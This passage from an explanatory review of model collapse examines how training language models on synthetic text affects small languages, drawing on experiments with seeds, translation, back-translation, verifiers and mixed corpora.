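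Its central test measured whether sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. For example, "My uncle sold a car to his neighbour" and "The nurse handed a towel to the patient" both describe something passing from one person to another, and both name the first person, then the thing, then the second person. In the unfiltered English runs, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Guo and colleagues see this as support for their theory, because ordinary accounts of collapse predict only a decline.

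The early rise might only mean that the model had removed noise from the web text. To check, the researchers started again with artificial passages that were already completely regular. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, and then fell to 0.33, so the fall is much clearer than the rise. Selecting the best 70% of passages in each generation kept the score up, but selecting a random 70% did not.

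A trend towards regular forms is especially concerning for languages with many irregular ones. Any English speaker will notice if a model writes "goed" for "went", but in a language with few readers online, such mistakes could stay in the training data longer.

### Replayed random numbers

Theory predicts slow collapse when samples are large, but some experiments report severe repetition within a few generations. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced one cause to the software that generates the text.

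Language models choose words using random numbers, which a computer produces from a starting value called a *seed*. The same seed always gives the same numbers. If a researcher sets one seed for a batch of prompts in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers at the same positions. Some words then appear in the same place in many unrelated texts, and training on those texts makes the words more likely. If the next generation of the model uses the same seed, the same random numbers raise the chance of those words again.

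Liu and Han tested this by having models continue the openings of English Wikipedia paragraphs. They measured the share of four-word sequences that were unique, which began at 98% or more. After three generations, the results for two models from the StableLM family were:

| Seed | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole batch, reused every generation | 15% | 5% |
| One for the whole batch, changed every generation | 96% | 98% |
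| A different one for each text, reused every generation | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| A different one for each text, changed every generation | 99.9% | 100% |

The rapid loss happened only when the texts shared a seed and the next generation reused that seed. By then, part of the damage was in the model itself. When StableLM-2-1.6B was given separate seeds again, 46% of its texts still opened with the phrase that had become dominant.

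This kind of collapse is mostly a laboratory problem. Text on the web comes from many people using different models and random numbers, so the same draws should rarely repeat across generations. But a shared seed may have exaggerated collapse in some published results. Liu and Han found signs of one in data from a peer-reviewed collapse experiment with Google's Gemma-2-27B. A shared seed can't explain the jackrabbits, because beam search does not draw words at random.

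Recursive training can still fail when the seeds are separate. Five of the eight models Liu and Han tested this way changed slowly, as theory predicts, but the other three became incoherent within three generations. The share of unique sequences in those three models' output stayed high because incoherent text seldom repeats itself, so a test that measured only variety would have missed the problem.

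### Several models sharing one pool

In all of these experiments, a model learns from its own output, but the web mixes the output of many models. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, simulated this on a small scale with three models, from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. They started with a pool of 20 English posts about cryptocurrencies, written by people. In each round, every model read a random half of the posts, wrote one sentence about the future of Bitcoin and added it to the pool.

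At first the models gave different kinds of answers. After 60 rounds, their answers meant nearly the same thing, and a measure of the distance between them had fallen from about 20 to about 5. Each model's own answers had also become less varied. By then, the pool held 180 synthetic posts and the original 20.

The human posts were there throughout, so accumulation did not preserve variety in this case. However, the models only read the posts before answering and never trained on them, and the experiment used a single question. Copying the prevailing opinion in a prompt may be different from losing the ability to express another one.

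## Whether collapse reaches small languages first

Nearly all experiments on model collapse so far have used English. In *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue that small languages will suffer from collapse first and most severely. Their position paper includes only one small experiment. The paper covers several kinds of "low-resource community", including people without the money or computers to train models, but its argument about languages rests on four claims.

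1. Machine text easily outweighs a small amount of human text.
2. A small language sits in the tail of a multilingual model, and collapse removes the tail first.
3. Machine text in a language will grow with its number of users, while human web text grows with people's money and access to technology.
4. New human text costs too much for these communities to write their way out of the problem.

### Small corpora and the multilingual tail

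Jarvis and colleagues point out that Schaeffer and colleagues' forecast of trillions of models before total collapse assumes a huge dataset, which most languages don't have.

According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, the sample has to grow with every generation to prevent collapse. But later samples come from the latest model, which can generate as much text as needed, so a small human corpus doesn't by itself make them small. The small corpus does harm in the first generation, when the model trained on it misses rare words.

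Jarvis and colleagues expect multilingual models to get worse at small languages faster than at large ones. A multilingual model learns from one mixture of text, and FineWeb2 has about one Faroese word for every 120,000 words of English on the web. If a model trained in those proportions wrote without being told which language to use, it would almost never write Faroese. The next model would then have even less Faroese to learn from. Jarvis and colleagues call it "an open question" what happens when only the small language's text is machine-made.

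Related evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems. In *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), this training pushed models to reason in the language that dominated their original training data. The shift was slight in Chinese and Japanese, moderate in Korean and severe in Thai and Ukrainian. Neither Thai nor Ukrainian is a small language, and the experiment did not pass text from one generation of models to the next, but the results suggest that further training can degrade a model's weaker languages first.

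### Which languages would fill up fastest

Jarvis and colleagues describe a best case in which machine text makes up the same share of every language. Small languages would then have no special disadvantage, and large ones might be harmed more at first. They think it more likely that cheap generation will spread faster than other kinds of internet access. A language with many speakers and few web pages would then have a larger share of machine text than English.

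That share depends on who publishes the machine text. Suppose people publish 100 words of chatbot text for each speaker of their language. Suppose, separately, that websites publish 100 million words of machine translation in each language, whatever its size. Both figures are invented, and the table treats all the words now in FineWeb2 as human-written.

| Language | Speakers | Words in FineWeb2 | Machine share with chatbot text | Machine share with mass translation |
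|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 80 million | 891 million | 90% | 10% |
| Icelandic | 350,000 | 1.7 billion | 2% | 6% |
| Faroese | 70,000 | 95 million | 7% | 51% |

If machine text grows with the number of users, Telugu is in the most danger and Faroese is fairly safe. Mass translation reverses that order because it adds as much text to Faroese as to Telugu. The Greenlandic Wikipedia was closer to the mass translation case, since most of its machine text came from people who didn't speak the language. So the claim that machine text grows with the number of users fits populous languages with little web text much better than languages with few speakers.

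The measurements so far can't show which pattern is more common. The latest count pooled all languages other than English and mostly left out machine translation.

### The price of human text

Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people for the text behind a large language model would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training it. They add that synthetic text raises the amount of data a model needs. In the linear model they use from *Strong Model Collapse*, cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes ten times as many examples with only real data, or 10,000 instead of 1,000. If 10% of the data is synthetic, it takes a hundred times as many.

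The hundredfold figure depends on how much the synthetic data differ from the real data. In that model, a 10% synthetic share adds an error of 0.01 times this mismatch. The figures for real data imply that the rest of the error is about 100 divided by the number of examples. A mismatch of 0.9 then gives the hundredfold increase, but a mismatch of 0.5 gives a twentyfold one. With a mismatch of 1 or more, no amount of data would be enough.

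The cost estimate also concerns the enormous corpora used to train the largest models. At 500 words an hour, one person could write five million words in 10,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. That would double the corpus of a language at the top of the extreme-low tier. Six years' salary may be more than a community can raise, but it is a tiny fraction of the cost of an English corpus. New writing could therefore change the human share most cheaply in the smallest languages.

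Jarvis and colleagues also describe a dilemma for communities that can't pay. If these communities publish no machine text while everyone else does, their language becomes an even smaller part of the multilingual mixture. They may add synthetic text to their own language just to keep it represented, which Jarvis and colleagues think is probably better than letting its share shrink further.

### Forms that disappear within a language

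A language can keep its share of the training data and still lose variety. Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, argues that language models favour common words and constructions, and that repeatedly training models on each other's text could eliminate the uncommon ones.

Her clearest example comes from her earlier work on machine translation. The English word "president" can become *président* or *présidente* in French, depending on the person's gender. The translation systems chose the masculine form too often, and the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared.

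This kind of loss can happen however much text a system learns from. Suppose a translation system learns from French texts in which 20% of the presidents are women, and the English sentences it translates give no clue to gender. If it always picks the more likely form, it will write *président* every time, and the share of the feminine form will fall from 20% to zero in one round.

Translation from English puts at risk any distinction that English doesn't make. Māori, for example, has four common words for "we", depending on whether the group has two people or more than two and whether it includes the listener. An English sentence often doesn't specify either, so a system that always chose the most likely word would overuse it. A Māori corpus full of such translations could be grammatical and still give a model trained on it a poor sense of when to use the other three.

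Vanmassenhove also cites a study of Irish in which language models respelled English words to look Irish. Irish speakers do this too, so a respelled word isn't necessarily a mistake. Languages lose words all the time, as when "X-ray" replaced "Roentgenogram", but their speakers also invent new ones. She worries that models will remove many more words than they invent. She concedes that other researchers might see the same narrowing as useful standardisation.

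The narrowing is hard to notice because a single machine-written text can have a wide vocabulary. Vanmassenhove points out that human variety shows up across many writers, while researchers often compare one machine text with one human text. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, reports that after nine generations of training GPT-2 on its own English output, the number of different words in a large sample had fallen by 43%. Yet within 100-word passages, the share of different words had risen from 75% to 84%, a misleading sign of richness like the one in Liu's study.

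Most of Vanmassenhove's evidence comes from large languages. She assumes that minority languages and those with many word forms will suffer more, but does not test this assumption.

### The GPT-2 experiment

Jarvis and colleagues support their position with one experiment. They measured GPT-2's perplexity on sentences in several languages that use the Latin alphabet. English and French had lower perplexity than Indonesian and Albanian, which they take as a sign that lower-resource languages lie closer to the tail. They then had GPT-2 generate samples in each language and added these to the original sentences. Perplexity fell in every language, and the languages' curves began to overlap. They interpret this as the homogenising effect of collapse.

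GPT-2 is a poor choice for comparing languages because its training text was mostly English. Its perplexity on another language partly measures how unlike English that language is, and Indonesian has high perplexity despite its very large web corpus. Swedish and Polish shifted most, and they aren't small languages either.

The shift can occur without collapse. The paper describes adding generated text to the pool but doesn't describe retraining GPT-2 on it. Text from a model usually has low perplexity under that same model, so adding it will lower the average even if the model hasn't degraded. Suppose 15,000 human sentences in one language have an average log-perplexity of 6, and 15,000 in another have an average of 4. Adding 5,000 generated sentences with an average of 3 to each lowers the first average by 0.75 and the second by 0.25. The first average falls three times as far because GPT-2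 predicted that language less well, so its average started higher.

The paper's sample sizes are also inconsistent. The caption gives 15,000 original sentences and 5,000 generated samples for each language, while the main text gives 16,000 sentences and 2,000 samples. Jarvis and colleagues call the result preliminary, and it adds almost nothing to the argument.

### Recursive training outside English

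No one appears to have published an experiment that trains models recursively on text in a small language, or one that follows a single multilingual model over several generations and compares how fast it declines in large and small languages. The closest experiments use separate runs in larger languages.

Srivastava ran nine generations of training in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese, starting each time from a small model for that language. The models trained on literary texts and then on their own output, which they generated either with a top-p of 0.8, which cut off the least likely words, or with no cut-off. The table gives the change in the number of different words in a sample of 13,000.

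| Language | Top-p of 0.8 | No cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| English | −89% | −29% |
| German | −92% | −32% |
| Spanish | −90% | −10% |
| Hindi | −91% | −35% |
| Chinese (characters) | −78% | −58% |

The cut-off affected vocabulary loss much more than the language did, at least among the four languages whose vocabulary was counted in words. Hindi lost about as much vocabulary as English. The comparison is rough because the models and books differed between languages. For example, the Hindi model had half as many layers as the Chinese one.

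Writing systems made a larger difference when the models wrote at higher temperatures, which make them choose unlikely words more often. At a temperature of 1.1 with no cut-off, Chinese characters fell from 85% of the text to 2.2% after nine generations, and Latin-alphabet fragments replaced them. Hindi kept more of its script. At a temperature of 2, Devanagari, the Hindi script, fell from 77% of the text to 24%, while English text kept its usual letters.

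The likely cause is the list of word pieces each model builds its text from. Only 51 of the 50,257 entries in the Chinese model's list contain a complete Chinese character. The model has to build nearly all its characters from several pieces in the right order, so a few random choices produce something else. Srivastava treats this as a rule of thumb based on three models. If it holds more widely, a small language with its own script could be at risk in any model whose list mostly covers other scripts.

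Jarvis and colleagues also suggest that collapse may look different in languages such as Turkish and Swahili, which build long words from many parts and so have many rare word forms. Guo and colleagues report that after ten generations, their score for the regularity of word forms had risen from 0.71 to 0.91 in Turkish and from 0.62 to 0.87 in English. Turkish changed no faster than English by this measure, although it had less room to rise. The score covers only regularity, so the Turkish models could still have lost many rare words.

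A first experiment in a small language would need little computing power, but it would require a corpus known to be human-written and speakers to judge the output. It should also generate each text with its own random seed, since Liu and Han found that reusing seeds can cause a rapid collapse unrelated to the language.

### A toy model of the synthetic share

Without such an experiment, a toy model can at least show how the synthetic share might matter. It is an illustration, not a finding. Let h be the error of a model trained on human text alone, s the synthetic share of the training data, and d the error that each generation adds to the text it writes. Suppose the next model's error is a weighted average of the two sources:

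next error = (1 − s) × h + s × (current error + d)

The error stops changing when the next error equals the current one. Solving for that value gives

final error = h + s × d / (1 − s)

The part after the plus sign is the excess over a model trained only on human text. When d = 1 and the loop starts from such a model, the excess grows as follows.

| Synthetic share, s | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | In the long run |
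|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 7.6 | 19 |

The error stays bounded as long as each round includes some human text, but the bound rises steeply as the human share shrinks. If s is the machine-written share, there are s / (1 − s) machine words per human word, which is four at s = 0.8 and nineteen at s = 0.95. Doubling the amount of human text halves the excess error.

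The table also shows why a single round of training reveals so little. Synthetic shares of 0.8 and 0.95 produce almost the same error after one generation but very different final errors. At a share of 0.95, an error too small to notice after one round could end up twenty times as large. *KORMo* (2025) reports no collapse in a Korean and English model whose Korean training text was 69% synthetic, but that was after one round, in a language with plenty of text.

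An experiment in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) allows a rough check. Le repeatedly trained OPT-125m on English Wikipedia text, mixing a fixed share of freshly drawn human text into each round and starting each generation from the original OPT model. Perplexity on human text started at 47. In the table, the toy model uses h = 47 and d = 5, chosen to match the result with half human text.

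| Human share in each round | Toy model's error after 10 generations | Le's perplexity after 10 generations | Rare words still in the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52 | 52 | 89% |
| 30% | 58 | 56 | 81% |
| 10% | 76 | 68 | 69% |
| None | 97 | 102 | 59% |

The toy model gets the general pattern right but overestimates perplexity when the human share is small. With 10% human text, it predicts that perplexity would eventually reach 92, while Le's levelled off at 68. Srivastava also found that a little human text helps a lot. After nine generations with a top-p of 0.95, English perplexity had risen from 50 to 437 without any human text, but only to 82 with 10% mixed in. Some of that benefit may have come from the extra training steps that the added text required.

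Other results fit the toy model less well. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) trained models on logic expressions, whose correctness a program can check. The output stayed correct but became less varied, and fresh data slowed that decline without stopping it. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found that the loss of variety on Wikipedia text did not rise in proportion to the synthetic share. One suggested reason is that models learn more readily from synthetic text than from human text, so an even mixture may act like a mostly synthetic one.

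### Old text, prompts and other languages

In the toy model, all the synthetic text in each round comes from the latest model. On the web, older human text stays available, and keeping it in the training data limits how far errors can build up. Le also tested a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. Keeping all past data preserved every rare word in the training text, but perplexity still ended at 1.3 to 1.4 times its starting value, compared with 4.1 to 7.7 times when each round used only new machine text.

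Jarvis and colleagues answer that large, clean collections from before the chatbot era exist mainly for large languages. Old text also goes out of date. Le tested this with 2,000 invented facts, some of which changed from one generation to the next. The faster the facts changed, the more often the models gave answers that had once been true. A Faroese archive from 2019 preserves old verb forms well, but it has no words for things that became common later. Those words have to come from new writing, by people or machines.

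Another objection is that models don't choose their language at random. A chatbot writes Faroese because somebody asks for it, so the language won't disappear from its output just because it is rare in the mixture. Jarvis and colleagues accept that this makes the usual kind of collapse unlikely, which greatly weakens their claim about the multilingual tail. But a request for Faroese doesn't specify which Faroese words to use, so the narrowing that Vanmassenhove describes could continue.

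A multilingual model can also draw on what it learned from other languages. Le's experiment with OPT gives this some support. The models trained without fresh text kept 59% of their rare words, compared with the 33% or so they would have kept if each generation had passed on only word frequencies. Le suspects that the original OPT model, from which every generation started, was restoring the missing words. A small language has less of this protection. A model can apply facts and general patterns from English to Faroese, and some vocabulary from Icelandic, but it is unlikely to learn a rare Faroese word from another language.

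Sharing a model with other languages can also do harm. *MGhana-ST* (2026) compared separate and joint training for translating speech in four Ghanaian languages and dialects. Joint training lowered BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for overlap with a human translation, from 15.5 to 8.5 for Ewe and from 47.6 to 42.5 for Fante, and made no clear difference for Ga or Twi. The datasets were tiny, with only 1.6 hours of recordings for Fante, so large text models may behave differently. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that adding languages to a text model need not hurt the others if the others keep the same amount of training data. But repeating data from very small languages too often did hurt, because the model trained on more noisy text.

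### When the loop could improve the text

The strongest challenge to the argument is that d could be negative. Each generation might write better text than the one before, because translation systems have improved for reasons unrelated to the loop. In the toy model, with a synthetic share of 0.8 and d = −0.5, the final error is 2 lower than for a model trained only on human text. Error can't keep falling indefinitely, so d would have to move towards zero as the text improved. But while d stayed negative, a large synthetic share would help.

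Synthetic text could plausibly improve models for small languages because they start from a low baseline. A model trained only on five million words of human text will be poor, and much of the text already online is old, bad machine translation. If someone now translates the same English articles with a much better system, the average page in that language will improve, and the next model may learn from better text than the last one did.

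The improvement must come from outside the small corpus. Le notes that every remedy for collapse that works brings in outside information, such as fresh human text or a check on whether the output is correct. A translation system can draw on the English original and on what it learned from other languages, while a model that continues its own Faroese text has much less to correct it.

Quality could also improve while variety declines. A new translation system might make half as many grammatical mistakes as an old one and still choose the most common word for "we" every time. In that case, d would be negative for grammar and positive for the loss of rare forms. A test that counted only mistakes would show the loop improving the language even as rare forms continued to disappear.

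Some translation systems do improve by training on their own output. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models translated English sentences into a small language and back again, and earned a reward when the result resembled the original. After training, the returned English was closer in meaning to the original for five of six languages. The gains ranged from 0.02 for Friulian, spoken in north-eastern Italy, to 0.16 for Dyula, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. These scores measure only the returned English, so they don't establish that the Dyula translations became more natural.

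A more common method is *back-translation*. To train an English-to-Friulian system, developers machine-translate real Friulian sentences into English and train the system on the pairs. *Back-Translation Still Matters* (2026) reports that this mostly raises scores in low-resource translation. This loop is safer than the one on the web because only the English is synthetic, and people wrote the Friulian that the system learns from. Repeating the process brings smaller gains each time, according to earlier research summarised in *The Saturation Point of Backtranslation* (2025), and noisy translations can make the system worse.

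The system also has to translate fairly well at the start. *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2026) describes two ways back-translation alone often fails when a model has learned little of the language. The model may copy the sentence unchanged, so the round trip reproduces the original perfectly without translating it. Or it may write a fluent sentence unrelated to the original, which gives the reverse system nothing to learn from. Mixing in a small share of randomly paired sentences, usually 2% to 10%, discouraged copying, but too many made unrelated sentences more likely. A loop that improves Friulian could therefore still fail in a language that models can hardly translate.

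## When synthetic text helps a small language

Several experiments suggest that training on synthetic text can improve models when builders add it on purpose, contrary to the argument's third premise that such training makes them worse. In one of the largest, a model learned Swahili and Welsh entirely from machine translations, and its average score in each language was higher than that of every other model in the comparison, including some twice its size.

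### Swahili and Welsh from translated lessons

In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of about 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages selected by software for their educational value. They translated each sentence separately into nine languages and put the translated sentences back in their original order. For the translation they used NLLB-200-1.3B, an open system from Meta, deliberately choosing a fairly small one to see whether rough translations would be good enough. One graphics processor could translate the whole sample into one language within a week.

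The resulting corpus, TransWebEdu, has 1.7 trillion tokens including the English originals, with 184 billion in Swahili and 201 billion in Welsh. Wang and colleagues used about 1.5 trillion of the corpus's tokens to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model, TransWebLLM, from scratch. Across the nine languages other than English, it answered 43.8% of test questions correctly, the same as Gemma and more than Qwen2.5 (42.3%) and Llama 3.2 (40.4%).

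| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Swahili | Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (mainly English) | 1.4 billion | 0.3 trillion | 36.9 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.3 billion | 9 trillion | 38.3 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 38.0 | 31.8 |
| Gemma | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion | 40.2 | 32.3 |
| AfriTeVa (African languages) | 1 billion | 0.14 trillion | 40.6 | – |
| BritLLM (British languages) | 3 billion | not stated | – | 37.1 |
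| TransWebLLM | 1.3 billion | 1.5 trillion | 44.4 | 38.7 |

Wang and colleagues say their model matches its rivals with an order of magnitude less training data. That is roughly true for Llama and Qwen, but Gemma was trained on only a third more text than their model.

Most of the models compared with TransWebLLM perform poorly in Welsh, which makes its Welsh result less impressive. Llama, Qwen and Gemma all scored within a point of Pythia, which was trained mainly on English. The only strong competitor was BritLLM, which TransWebLLM beat by 1.6 points. That lead came mostly from school science questions, which suit a model trained on translated educational text. BritLLM did better on everyday physical reasoning and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

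Next, the team trained the model on another 90 billion tokens, about half of them ordinary web text in the ten languages. That web text made up less than 3% of the model's total training data up to that point. The Welsh score rose from 38.7 to 40.1 and the Indonesian score from 47.5 to 49.8, while the Swahili score stayed at 44.4.

On Global-MMLU, a four-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, TransWebLLM had scored 25.4% in Swahili, no better than guessing. A last round of training on 60 billion tokens, which included computer code, English questions and answers, and English web text rewritten as multiple-choice questions, raised the score to 31.1%, just above Gemma's 30.9%. The model may have learned new facts from this material, or mainly how to answer multiple-choice questions.

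### Adding Chichewa and Māori to an existing model

Few groups working on a small language can train a model from scratch. In the BYOL project, Zamir and colleagues instead added languages to Google's Gemma-3. They used one method for low-tier languages and another for extreme-low-tier languages.

For the low tier, the researchers worked on Chichewa and Māori. To choose their tools, they first translated 1,250 English sentences into Chichewa and back, then compared the results with the originals. Gemma-3 did best among the open models, and Microsoft's Azure Translator did best among the translation systems.

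When GPT-5 rewrote the Chichewa and Māori web pages, it also expanded on their topics and removed toxic material. A smaller version of GPT-5 did the same for the English educational pages before Azure translated them. The team also kept the rewritten English, which made up a third of the final mixture. The mixture had 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori. After training Gemma-3 on this mixture, the team taught it to follow instructions, mostly with English examples and their machine translations.

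Specialising in one language made the model worse at others. Zamir and colleagues corrected this by *merging* models, which means doing arithmetic on their parameters:

merged model = base + α × (Gemma's chat version − base) + β × (Chichewa version − base)

The first difference is the change from Google's instruction training, and the second is the change from the Chichewa training. Weights of α = 0.4 and β = 0.6 gave the best balance between Chichewa and English, and the merged model recovered nearly all of its ability in other languages.

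Before instruction training and merging, the four-billion-parameter model's average score had risen from 40.0 to 51.8 in Chichewa and from 36.1 to 47.7 in Māori. Both scores were higher than those of the original 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3. To see where the Chichewa gain came from, the team also trained the model on simpler mixtures.

| Training text added to Gemma-3 | Average Chichewa score |
|---|---|
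| None | 40.0 |
| Chichewa web pages | 48.8 |
| The same pages, rewritten by GPT-5 | 49.4 |
| Rewritten pages and English text | 49.6 |
| Rewritten pages, English text and machine-translated Chichewa | 51.8 |

About three quarters of the gain came from existing web pages. The machine translations added 2.2 points and the rewriting less than one point, so synthetic text helped much less than the total improvement suggests. The web pages probably also included some unlabelled machine translation, but training on them still helped a great deal.

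Even the 2.2 points may be partly an artefact, because Azure also translated most of the Chichewa tests. A model trained on a lot of Azure's Chichewa might do better on questions Azure translated. The evidence from individual tests is mixed. In Chichewa, the full training raised scores by an average of 12 points on the nine machine-translated tests but only 6 on the two multiple-choice tests translated by people. In Māori, the average gain was about 10 points on both kinds of test.

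### Inuktitut and back-translation

Zamir and colleagues built a system for Inuktitut, an extremely low-resource language, that translates the user's question into English, uses an existing model to answer it in English, and translates the answer back. They did this instead of teaching a language model to write Inuktitut. The approach depends on good translation, so they trained their own translation system on 1.3 million sentence pairs from the debates of Nunavut's legislature and about 30,000 from news articles and children's books.

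They added more training pairs by back-translation. To train the English-to-Inuktitut translator, they followed these steps:

1. Train a first translator from Inuktitut to English on the human-translated pairs.
2. Use it to translate 70,000 real Inuktitut sentences from the web into English.
3. Turn each pair around, so that the machine's English is the input and the original Inuktitut is the correct output.
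4. Train the English-to-Inuktitut translator on these pairs together with the human-translated ones.

Training teaches a translator to produce its output, not its input, so clumsy machine English in the input does little harm here. Errors of meaning can still get through. If the first translator renders "seal" as "dog", the second will learn to translate "dog" as the Inuktitut word for "seal". For the opposite direction, the team machine-translated 497,500 English sentences into Inuktitut, so the machine text was again the input.

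An ordinary language model has no such protection, because it learns to predict every word in its training text. TransWebLLM learned to write Swahili from NLLB's translations, including their mistakes.

The finished Inuktitut system scored higher than Azure on BLEU in both directions, with 32.8 against 29.2 when translating into English and 16.3 against 11.9 when translating into Inuktitut. These scores are for the whole system, so they don't show how much back-translation contributed. Three OpenAI models answered exam questions more accurately, by 11.5 to 14.6 percentage points, when the questions were first translated from Inuktitut into English. The exam was multiple-choice, so it didn't test the final step, in which the system writes an answer in Inuktitut. Users could post those answers online, where they would become part of the language's web text.

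### Why deliberate use works better

Builders who add synthetic text on purpose have other advantages besides being able to remove it.

Researchers who translate English text into a small language know that the content came from people. A translated lesson on photosynthesis may be awkward, but its facts and the order of its explanation come from the English original. Researchers also choose which English text to translate. Wang and colleagues chose educational pages instead of articles on topics like boating tips.

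Builders can also compare translation systems before using one. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) did this for *MultiSynt/MT*, a corpus of translations into 36 languages. A native speaker of each of seven languages rated ten documents from each of six systems, without knowing which system had produced them. The four general-purpose language models did much worse than the best specialised translator, so the team left them out.

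Builders can measure the effect of labelled synthetic text by training with and without it, as Zamir and colleagues did. Someone who crawls the web has to find the machine-generated text before running that comparison.

Extra machine processing can make synthetic text less useful, though. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque (2025) had a language model simplify English text before they translated it into Indonesian and Tamil, expecting it to be easier to translate. Simplification reduced the number of different words in the English text from 12.7 million to 9.6 million. Models trained on the simplified text's translations were worse at predicting text by native writers than models trained on translations of the original, probably because of this loss of variety.

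### Where a biased checker leads

Someone or something has to recognise bad output before it can be discarded. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a *verifier*, which could be a person or a better model, checks every synthetic example and the next model trains only on those the verifier accepts.

Their proof uses a linear model, like the one Gerstgrasser and colleagues used. The verifier has its own estimate of the model's weights, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". The verifier accepts an example if the answer is close enough to the estimate's prediction. The verifier's *bias* is the distance between its estimate and the true weights.

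In a single round, checking synthetic examples with a verifier reduces random error by removing examples that are far off, but it also pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate. The model improves if the reduction in random error outweighs this pull, which is likely when the verifier has little bias and accepts plenty of examples.

Over many rounds, the pull towards the verifier decides the outcome. After k rounds, the model's expected squared distance from the verifier's estimate is at most

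ρ^(2k) × (its squared distance at the start) + noise

where ρ is between 0 and 1. The noise vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, so the model ends up at the verifier's estimate, wherever it started. A stricter verifier makes it arrive sooner but doesn't change where it ends up.

Suppose the true value of some weight is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11 and the model starts at 7. If each round halves the distance to 11, the model moves to 9, 10, 10.5 and 10.75. Its error falls from 3 to zero in two rounds and then rises towards 1, so the final model is better than the first but worse than the model after the second round. A model that started at 10.2 would only get worse. With an unbiased verifier, either model would keep approaching the true value.

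The experiments fit this account, though they test only part of it. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then repeatedly on the best 10% of its own pictures, as chosen by a verifier model trained on 60,000 real digits. After 40 rounds, its pictures were nearly as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, it stopped improving early or got worse. The researchers also trained a small English language model to summarise news, keeping the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Because this verifier compared the summaries with correct answers, the experiment doesn't test how a biased verifier affects a language model.

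A verifier for a small language is likely to be biased. If a language model trained mainly on translations selects the best Swahili sentences, it may rank those that sound translated higher. Repeated selection would then make the text more correct but also more like English. Fluent speakers have biases too, for example towards their own dialect, but speakers from different regions could balance one another.

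### Translated and native text at similar sizes

To compare translated text with text by native writers, Idahl and colleagues trained one set of models on their translations and another on HPLT's crawled web text, in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens. The models trained on translations matched the others' final score after 28 billion tokens, and their own final score was about 15% higher.

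These results don't show that translated text is better than native text of the same quality, because the translations came from English pages that software had rated highly, while the native corpus was a broader sample of the web. Each result also comes from a single training run, and none of the five languages is a small one.

The tests may also favour translations. Many multilingual tests are translated from English, and Idahl and colleagues found that test questions tended to resemble their translated documents more than the crawled ones. Test scores also barely reflected the quality of the translations. In Swedish, models trained on the output of three translators scored about the same, although native speakers of other languages had rated the translators very differently. When a language model rated the fluency of the trained models' writing, the ranking matched the quality of the translators.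 It also rated their writing as no less fluent than that of models trained on native text, which slightly eases the concern about translationese.

Velasco and Roque's Tamil corpora are closer in size, with 4.8 billion translated tokens and 5.0 billion native ones. Their Indonesian corpora have 2.9 billion and 4.3 billion. They also trained the models built on translations further on native text, using 2.5 billion tokens for Tamil and 1 billion for Indonesian. The table shows how often each model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one; guessing would score 50%.

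| Language and parameters | Native text only | Translations only | Translations, then some native text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian, 124 million | 53.6 | 47.6 | 52.9 |
| Indonesian, 355 million | 52.4 | 50.5 | 53.7 |
| Indonesian, 774 million | 57.4 | 49.7 | 54.5 |
| Tamil, 124 million | 71.5 | 66.2 | 69.1 |
| Tamil, 355 million | 62.8 | 65.5 | 72.8 |
| Tamil, 774 million | 70.9 | 62.8 | 72.8 |

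Translations alone were worse than native text in five of the six rows. The scores are erratic. The middle-sized Tamil model did worse on native text than the smallest one, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The clearest result was that models trained first on translations always predicted native text better than models trained only on the same amount of native text. In Tamil, translations plus 2.5 billion native tokens even beat 5 billion native tokens alone, although the translator was poor, scoring 4.6 out of 100 on BLEU. This bears on the third premise because a small language usually has a fixed amount of native text. The practical choice is whether to add translations to it, and on this evidence adding them helps.

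### Idioms, grammar and local knowledge

Average scores can hide gaps in what a model learns from translated text. On tests of French grammar and vocabulary, TransWebLLM averaged 65%, the lowest of all the models tested, and the next lowest averaged 72%. After the further training with web text, it scored 75%. Some of that gain may come from the extra training itself, but its size suggests that native text matters a great deal for learning grammar and vocabulary.

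Two Indonesian tests of cause and effect show a similar pattern. The first is adapted from an English test, while Indonesian speakers wrote the second from scratch, with questions about local life. Each question in both tests has two answer choices, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Adapted from English | Written by Indonesian speakers |
|---|---|---|
| TransWebLLM | 60.6 | 49.6 |
| TransWebLLM after training with web text | 65.8 | 59.8 |
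| Gemma | 64.4 | 56.0 |
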